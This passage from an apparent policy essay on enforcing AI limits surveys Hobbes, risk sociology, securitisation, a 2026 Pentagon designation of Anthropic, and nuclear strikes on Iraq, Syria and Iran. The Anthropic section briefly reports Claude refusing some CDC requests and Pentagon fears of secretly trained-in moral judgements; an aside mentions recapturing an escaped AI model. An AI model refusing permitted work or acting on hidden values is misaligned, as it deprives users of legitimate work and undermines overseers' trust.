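Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what will happen. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that AI could give any country decisive superiority, an even chance that the United States would get there first, and an even chance that it would then use this power to destroy the Chinese state. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent. If Chinese leaders consider a preventive war a tenth as bad as that outcome, and expect the war to prevent it, they would attack whenever the chance exceeded 10 per cent. Persuading them that the United States would have only a one in four chance of using its superiority this way would lower the combined chance to about 6 per cent. A modest gain in trust could then prevent a war, although Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint is the best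 strategy available. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic and argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

Resilience can also discourage attacks, because a rival has less reason to launch one that would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry better able to survive disruption, inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. This conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. A country might protect its data centres to prevent a war, but its rival might fear losing the last chance to prevent a monopoly and strike before the work was complete.

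Which of them is right depends on how a frightened government would react, and modelling cannot settle that. Becker's condition has the same limitation. It shows that a $500 million penalty will not deter an offence worth $50 million if inspectors catch one offender in twenty, but someone has to measure the share they catch. That is at least possible with firms, because there are many of them and regulators keep records. Nobody can measure how often a nuclear power gives up its data centres under threat, because no government has yet made that demand.

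## Sociology: social order and the politics of catastrophe

Becker's model assumes that people obey a rule when they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes built a theory of government on a similar idea in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no common power to fear will end up fighting, because even someone who wants peace has reason to strike before a neighbour does. His solution was a sovereign strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping their agreements.

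Fear was only part of Hobbes's account. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the legal scholar Daryl Levinson's book *Law for Leviathan*, points out that Hobbes distinguished between being obliged by a promise and being compelled to keep it by fear of punishment. Many later writers blurred the two and came to treat law as a means of control. A government can have plenty of force but little authority, and a rule about AI would need both.

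### Why most people obey most rules

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, observed in 1893 that every contract depends on rules that nobody wrote into it, such as the shared belief that people should keep their word. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons called Hobbes's puzzle "the problem of order" in 1937. He argued that purely self-interested people would use force and fraud whenever it benefited them, so a stable society needs values that its members have learned to share. Fear cannot fully replace those values, because the sovereign's own soldiers also need a reason to obey.

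The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how this works in Shasta County, California, where cattle often strayed onto other people's land. The law on who had to pay for the damage varied across the county, but he found that neighbours mostly ignored it, and many misunderstood it. They expected owners to fetch their animals and make good any damage, and they let small debts even out over the years. They gossiped about bad neighbours before trying anything harsher. In *Order without Law* (1991), Ellickson concluded that such norms work well in close-knit groups, whose members know each other's reputations and expect to meet again.

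The researchers at the leading AI laboratories are a little like those ranchers. Many know one another, change employers often and care what their colleagues think. If they came to despise companies that released models without testing whether they could help someone make biological weapons, those companies would find it hard to hire. The researchers' disapproval would have much less effect on a stranger in another country who had downloaded an open model.

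On a purely Hobbesian view, a government whose AI rule is widely rejected needs more inspectors and larger penalties. The sociologists would add that rejection also deprives inspectors of help. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 firms and inspectors can investigate 50 a year. If 950 firms accept the rule and report the 50 that break it, inspectors can investigate every offender. If half the firms reject the rule and nobody reports anyone, inspectors choosing at random have a 5 per cent chance of catching a given offender each year. Deterring a firm that saves $50 million by skipping a safeguard would then require a penalty of more than $1 billion.

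People can come to accept a rule they first rejected. Many drivers resented compulsory seat belts and later wore them without thinking about it. But those drivers kept their cars, while opponents of a total ban on advanced AI would have to get used to going without it. They would also never see the catastrophe that the ban was supposed to prevent.

The difficulty is greater between states. Levinson describes international law as "law without settlement" and "law without the sword", because no single authority can decide what the rules mean and none can make a powerful state obey them. An AI treaty would have both problems. Hobbes's remedy would be a world sovereign, which would carry the same dangers of tyranny as Bostrom's proposal. Without a sovereign, a treaty would depend heavily on governments accepting its limits as reasonable.

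### Catastrophe and emergency powers

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He claimed that industrial societies increasingly argue over dangers they have created, such as radiation and toxic chemicals. These dangers cross borders, can last for generations and may exceed what any insurer would cover. Most people cannot detect them without experts, whom they may not trust. Because so many companies and agencies contribute to these dangers, none has to answer for them. Beck called this "organised irresponsibility". In *World Risk Society* (1999) he extended the argument to the whole planet.

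Beck hoped that shared danger would push governments to cooperate. He also feared that the duty to prevent the worst would become an excuse for authoritarian rule, and that a state of emergency would become normal. Emergency powers are especially hard to challenge when the disaster has never happened, because officials can say that the powers prevented it.

Beck relied mostly on examples and did not measure how often catastrophic risks lead to emergency rule. Chernobyl fits his theory poorly, because a disaster can destroy a government's authority as well as increase it. Mikhail Gorbachev later suggested that the accident, more than his own reforms, may have caused the Soviet Union's collapse. Beck's claim about insurance was also too strong. The sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle found that insurers continued to cover terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with help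 from governments. If insurers covered AI on similar terms, they could demand safety measures without anyone declaring an emergency.

### Why groups fear different dangers

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why people worry about some dangers and neglect others that are just as deadly. Douglas had studied the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and pneumonia, but worried mostly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they tended to blame on the misconduct of powerful people.

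Douglas and Wildavsky's *Risk and Culture* argues that the dangers Americans fear depend on how their groups are organized. In their account, people in hierarchies fear threats to order, such as war and crime, while people who live by trade fear whatever disrupts markets. Voluntary groups cannot force their members to stay, so they hold together by warning of enormous dangers that corrupt outsiders have created. The book's main example of such a group is the environmental movement.

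The AI debate fits this scheme fairly well. Defence officials worry about China, investors about regulation and campaigners about extinction, and each fear supports institutions that the group already favours. However, many of the people who fear extinction work for AI companies, which the scheme would not predict. Critics also complained that Douglas and Wildavsky explained away environmentalists' fears while treating industry's confidence as needing no explanation. Even a good explanation of why a group selects a danger leaves open whether the danger is real, and some selected dangers, such as lightning, did kill people.

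If every group selects its own dangers, it matters who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and some safety organisations of taking this decision away from democratic institutions. They argue that talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk has helped justify lower safety standards for military AI. They take as their example Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who believed that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk.

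Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A 1 per cent chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about 1,000 expected deaths a year per million, ten times his limit. Khlaaf and Myers West consider such risks speculative and would not accept the 1 per cent figure. But anyone who does accept it should want stricter standards for AI than for nuclear power, so the figure is a poor reason for deploying AI faster.

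### Accidents and worst cases

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding safety devices may increase the danger by making the system more complex.

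Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict genetic engineering research, and keep improving safer systems such as air travel. So a person can support a total ban on a technology without believing its makers are malicious. Other researchers have studied organisations, including aircraft carrier crews, that run dangerous systems for years with few serious accidents. Both lines of research rely on case studies, which cannot show how often an AI laboratory would fail.

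Perrow's theory also gives reason to worry about enforcement by sabotage. A system that watched foreign data centres, interpreted ambiguous signals and attacked within hours would itself be complex and tightly coupled, so the theory would lead us to expect false alarms that people discover too late. Inspections and deadlines for a reply would loosen the coupling, but would also give a guilty government more time.

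Lee Clarke, another sociologist of disasters, studied plans for emergencies that nobody knows how to handle. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called many of them "fantasy documents" because they reassure the public more than they prepare anyone. Oil companies had plans for a huge spill in Alaska but could not contain the oil when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. A company's plan to recapture an escaped AI model or a government's plan to destroy every hidden data centre could also be a fantasy document.

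In *Worst Cases* (2006), Clarke defends thinking about what could happen as well as what probably will, but he does not conclude that the public needs firmer control. Research on disasters shows that ordinary people seldom panic and usually help one another. In 2008, Clarke and Caron Chess argued that officials can themselves panic, often because they expect the public to. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, exaggerated reports of looting and violence diverted police and troops from rescue work.

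### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory of securitisation in 1998. In their account, a speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival, and proposes an exceptional measure to save it. If the audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the claim, the measure becomes legitimate even though it breaks the normal rules of politics.

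*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay that applies the theory to AI, illustrates it with a coal-fired power station near a border, whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Hardly anyone would expect that country to bomb the power station. But if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a realistic option. The number of deaths therefore does not determine which dangers people treat as security matters.

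Audiences often reject such claims. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the failure to stop climate change a "collective suicide pact" while lamenting how little governments were doing. When audiences do accept such a claim, the consequences can be serious. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that securitisation is associated with greater executive power, secrecy, state violence and the suspension of individual rights. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics.

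Wording may affect which measures seem acceptable. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American statements about AI and linked threat language to extraordinary measures and risk language to ordinary regulation. Close reading of speeches can show how officials justify a policy, but surveys and experiments are needed to test whether the wording changes people's opinions.

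### Acting in the name of humanity

In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed a framework called "existential security", which would protect humanity much as national security protects a state. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that the framework could extend the power of existing states instead of replacing their rivalries. Nobody has been chosen to speak for humanity, so whoever claims to do so also decides whose interests count. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would enforce the interests of the strongest countries and present them as everyone's.

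Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as if they were threats. A threat is direct and close, whereas a risk is a condition that makes future harm possible. Almost any piece of research or computer hardware could be such a condition, so emergency powers over risks have no obvious limit. They cite Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where this leads. Their evidence is the history of security as an idea and of violence committed in the name of humanity or civilisation. This history gives good reason for suspicion, but it does not show how likely a future AI agency would be to abuse its powers.

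Sears later asked why governments so rarely act on threats to humanity. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, his dissertation traced the outcome to the great powers, because no world body has the authority to act for everyone. These powers can agree on extraordinary measures when they see humanity as endangered, but fear of rivals prevails when each sees its own nation as endangered. Sears expected the result to depend on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence, and what leaders believed about the threat.

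He compared ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists four as at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The six that failed concerned international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

The tally depends heavily on how success is defined. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions whether the ban on biological weapons belongs among the successes, since the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggests counting the agreement to limit defences against ballistic missiles as a success, which Sears did not. Uchaev (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, finds no successful attempt for either nuclear weapons or climate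 change. Ten cases that scholars classify differently cannot give a reliable failure rate, but they show that the size of a danger has not been enough to bring the great powers together.

Timing may explain some of the failures. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons survived. Its summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes a dilemma. When the bomb was new, leaders disagreed about how dangerous it was, and by the time they agreed, it had become hard to give up. The chance of nuclear war in any one year also seemed low, so each generation could enjoy the benefits and leave most of the danger to later ones. If AI follows the same course, a ban would be easiest to introduce early, when the evidence for it is weakest.

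Hobson and Corry worry about too much power exercised for humanity, while Sears found too little action on its behalf. Both can be right, because governments that hear about an AI catastrophe may accept that AI is a matter of survival and conclude that they must build it before their rivals do. *Against Aschenbrenner* finds this reasoning in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. A word count is a crude measure, but Aschenbrenner also writes that the United States "must win". Using the fear of extinction to argue for a global ban could therefore help cause an arms race, or a strike by one country claiming to act for everyone.

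### Crime control before any crime

Within a country, the same wish to act early changes how police and courts work. The criminologist Lucia Zedner wrote in 2007 of a shift towards a "pre-crime" society, in which the state tries to identify and restrain dangerous people before they commit an offence. In Britain, for example, the home secretary could impose control orders on terrorism suspects without a conviction between 2005 and 2011. Some suspects had to stay indoors for 18 hours a day, until the country's highest court ruled in 2007 that this unlawfully deprived them of their liberty.

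Richard Ericson, in *Crime in an Insecure World* (2007), called such measures "counter-law". Governments that fear a catastrophe come to see the usual protections for suspects as obstacles, because those protections require evidence of a crime they are trying to prevent. So they pass laws that weaken the protections and expand surveillance. Ericson and Zedner drew on legislation and court cases, which document the loss of safeguards well but cannot show how many attacks the new powers prevented.

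When attackers are rare, even an accurate monitoring system can flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose 100 million people use an AI model and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that detects 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Roughly one flagged user in 1,000 would be dangerous. That might justify reviewing their conversations, but not arresting them all. A graduated response, such as the criminologist John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, suits such weak evidence better.

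Zedner thinks some prevention is justified. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), she and Andrew Ashworth accept that the state has a duty to protect people from serious harm, and ask what limits should apply when it uses force to do so. Licensing an AI company is easier to justify than detaining a suspect, because licensing doesn't require guessing what a person intends.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

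In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on AI, so it was not trying to prevent AI misuse. But the case shows how far a government can loosen the legal limits on its actions against an AI company by invoking security.

Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or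 perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

The securitising statements came on 27 February. President Trump wrote that Anthropic was endangering American lives and national security, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies began cutting off access the same day. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March. Later that month, the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* noted that the government had never applied this designation to a domestic company.

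The government had serious reasons for wanting a different supplier. A commander cannot stop during an operation to ask a company's permission. Yet the Pentagon's negotiator said that Anthropic had proposed real-time calls for exceptions to one of its limits. The government also worried that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into a model and that the military would discover them too late. Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may refuse the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech also thinks the Pentagon had a legitimate concern,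 but calls the designation "excessively punitive".

The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, without first giving it a proper chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, a Pentagon official had written to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check" to punish critics.

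The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

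The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the statutes. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The other law includes the words "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to cover a supplier with no hostile purpose. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority also excused procedural failings because a prior hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. On that reasoning, a company has less right to a hearing when the official is already set on a decision. The ruling may not last. The government opposed a rehearing in November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers one likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive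 rulings since 2018.

Security language therefore weakened the limits without removing them. Both courts reviewed the decision, and one struck it down. The government acted within hours, but the California injunction took a month, and in that time more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could silence people who understand the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse". If they are right, heavy-handed security powers could make a real catastrophe harder to foresee.

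The California statute requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", which is close to the third premise of the argument for force. Hegseth signed such a finding, but Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The obvious milder measure was to end the contract, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A law that allowed force against AI companies would need judges who can and do ask for the evidence behind such a finding before force is used.

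## The historical record: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Since 1945, governments have tried to control weapons that could kill millions of people by banning some, inspecting others and occasionally bombing the sites where rivals were making them. This history is the best available evidence on whether force reduces a catastrophic risk and whether milder measures would work as well, but the cases are few and none involves software.

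### Three policies for the bomb

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, own, use or threaten to use such weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the treaty does not authorize its members to force one to disarm. It relies on persuasion, and its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, as an earlier treaty did with landmines.

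Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued from 1981 that the world could tolerate more nuclear states and that the slow spread of the bomb might even prevent wars, because no government would attack a country that could destroy it in return. In 2012 he published an essay called "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb". But Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the danger can begin before a state has any weapons. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and India abandoned the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid could well have started a war.

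The absence of nuclear war since 1945 fits Waltz's theory, but it could also be luck. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without one.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. They also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The agency's board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was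 leaving.

Enforcement of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) resembles ordinary coercive enforcement, except that the treaty's rules are openly unequal. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who can veto any penalty, are also the five states the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### Why so few states have the bomb

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built them, and nine have them now, because South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

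The early forecasts may have been too high, since many governments never wanted an expensive weapon that would alarm their neighbours, and some had an ally's protection instead. Many scholars also credit American policy. According to Bell (2023), the United States worked with the Soviet Union to build the NPT system, persuaded reluctant states to join, and used its influence over other countries' nuclear power industries. It also took the less principled step of making deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their arsenals out of public view.

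The clearest evidence about penalties comes from political scientist Nicholas Miller's article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), which combines statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new record of American sanctions. Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions believable. Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. Nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple in the decades after, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

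This pattern makes sanctions look less effective than they are. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 15. The five that go ahead care least about sanctions, and only one gives in when they are imposed. Because of this selection effect, anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will see one success in five, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

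Miller finds that the states most dependent on the United States were the most likely to hold back, which makes it less likely that the decline in new programmes merely coincided with American sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned work they had begun. New programmes might also have become rarer because the states that most wanted the bomb had already tried to get it, and because the NPT gave the rest some assurance about their neighbours. In a roundtable for the scholarly forum ISSF, Julia MacDonald calls Miller's emphasis on sanctions convincing.

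A threat of sanctions also needs a believable promise to lift them. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has repeatedly broken that promise. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States left a nuclear agreement that Iran was complying with.

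### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that was not yet running. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States in 1991, and many American officials credited the raid.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Iraq's Osirak reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, and estimates of what Osirak could make in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (the Israelis). Producing enough for one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods, at a site where French technicians worked every day. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped doing so.

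After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from detention to work on a secret bomb. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice, so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's loss while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

Jeremy Tamsett makes the best defence of the raid, arguing that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, a harder process that Iraq had not mastered by 1991. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) accepts in *Revisiting Osirak* that the new route was slower. But she concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and that a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

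Reiter differs on one important point, writing that Saddam ordered a bomb in 1979. That claim comes from the defector Khidhir Hamza, whom several people who knew the programme later called unreliable. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid started the bomb project, but if Hamza was right, it may have accelerated one that already existed. Within ten weeks of the raid, American intelligence analysts assessed it as a temporary setback that may have "heightened Iraq's interest" in the bomb (quoted in The Independent, 2021).

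The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's weapons programme. American bombers missed many of their targets and left some sites untouched because American officials did not know about them. UN inspectors then found and dismantled most of what remained. Iraq let them in only because it had lost the war, so force contributed a great deal, but bombing alone would have left much of the programme in place.

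### Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2007

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons it no longer had. Inspectors had returned four months earlier. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 civilians.

The case for this war failed on the first of the five premises in the argument for force, because Iraq had no arsenal to cause the expected loss. The mistake was understandable. Iraq had deceived inspectors throughout the 1980s, so officials took gaps in its records as signs of further deception. A government that has stopped deceiving inspectors can find it very hard to prove that it has.

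Syria is the strongest case for a preventive strike. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. Few governments complained. Syria bulldozed the ruins and, as far as anyone knows, has never rebuilt the reactor. Four years after the strike the country fell into civil war, and the jihadist group Islamic State eventually captured the surrounding region. If the reactor had been running by then, it could have become a serious danger.

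Conditions in Syria were unusually favourable for an attack. The country had one essential site, relied on a foreign supplier and was years from a weapon. President George W. Bush had declined Israel's request that the United States carry out the attack. He wrote in his memoirs that destroying the target would have been easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". No such blowback followed, perhaps partly because Israel kept quiet about the raid and let Syria pretend that nothing important had happened.

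### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a much harder target, with 20 declared nuclear facilities and some of its most important equipment underground. In 2015 it had accepted strict limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. After the United States withdrew from that agreement, Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* reports that the attacks destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two. Before the war the agency had seen no sign of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon,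 although it believes Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

In November 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get a bomb, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. He added that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild.

But the bombing also left the agency unable to monitor most of the programme. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, and Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, but inspectors have never seen it and still do not know exactly where it is. Weiss (2026) explains in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that they had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day.

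The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, the war's fourth month, Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) described a fragile ceasefire, an American blockade of Iranian ports and high fuel prices around the world. The war was meant to reduce a nuclear danger, but it also put a working reactor in a neighbouring country at risk. In May a drone strike damaged an electrical installation serving the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed backup diesel generators, according to Rafael Grossi's statement to the IAEA's board (IAEA, 2026).

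In September the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, the first such referral in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that Russia and China voted against it and could veto any serious action by the Council.

In its latest report on Iran, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material (*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Business Times). It cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained of Iranian "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr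 in the previous quarter.

The agency's statement does not mean that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran may have lost much of the uranium under rubble. But the strikes damaged a large programme that inspectors could watch, and inspectors can no longer watch most of what remains. The strikes may deserve some of the credit if Iran never builds a weapon, and some of the blame if it builds one in secret.

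Bombing a state soon after inspecting it also gives other governments a reason to keep inspectors out. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only once the attacks and threats have stopped. MIRI's draft treaty also combines inspections with military strikes, so it would give governments the same reason to refuse inspectors.

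### Patterns across many strikes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The cases that stopped short of an attack matter because researchers can't tell from attacks alone what makes an attack more likely. Three factors increased the likelihood: an earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and opposed foreign policies. Other researchers later reanalyzed the data and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't establish why the attacks happened.

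Surprisingly, the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter attackers overall, though it clearly did in some cases. Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and the United States considered attacking North Korea's in 1994, but fear of the military consequences helped prevent both attacks. The most likely explanation is that governments ignore the consequences only when they are frightened enough. This is worrying because some governments may come to see AI as a threat to survival.

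China tested a bomb in 1964. Kennedy had worried that Mao Zedong's government would behave more aggressively once it had one, but China has never used a nuclear weapon. Nobody can know what an American attack would have led to.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also examined whether strikes delay nuclear weapons programmes, using 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. Strikes worked best against programmes that were far from producing a weapon, which is also when the legal and ethical case for preventive force is weakest.

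The peacetime result rests on only two raids, Osirak and al-Kibar. A method that works half the time has a one-in-four chance of succeeding twice in a row, so two successes would prove little even if everyone agreed that Osirak was one. Israel also chose those targets partly because they were easy. Each country had a single essential site and little ability to hit back, so the raids provide little evidence about striking a state with dozens of sites and a nuclear arsenal.

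Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* and thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. The prediction failed, but their theory can explain why, since Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, a year before the bombing. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and could rebuild without foreign help. The Isfahan plant and the missing uranium fit that forecast fairly well.

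In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that a state in the early stages of a nuclear program may give up after a strike because starting again costs too much. Under her hypothesis, a state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. She considers this plausible, but there are too few cases to test it.

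Some governments have targeted scientists instead of buildings. Researchers at Georgia Tech count at least four countries that have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to try to stop nine national nuclear programmes.

### A ban without inspectors and a ban with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, and the wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

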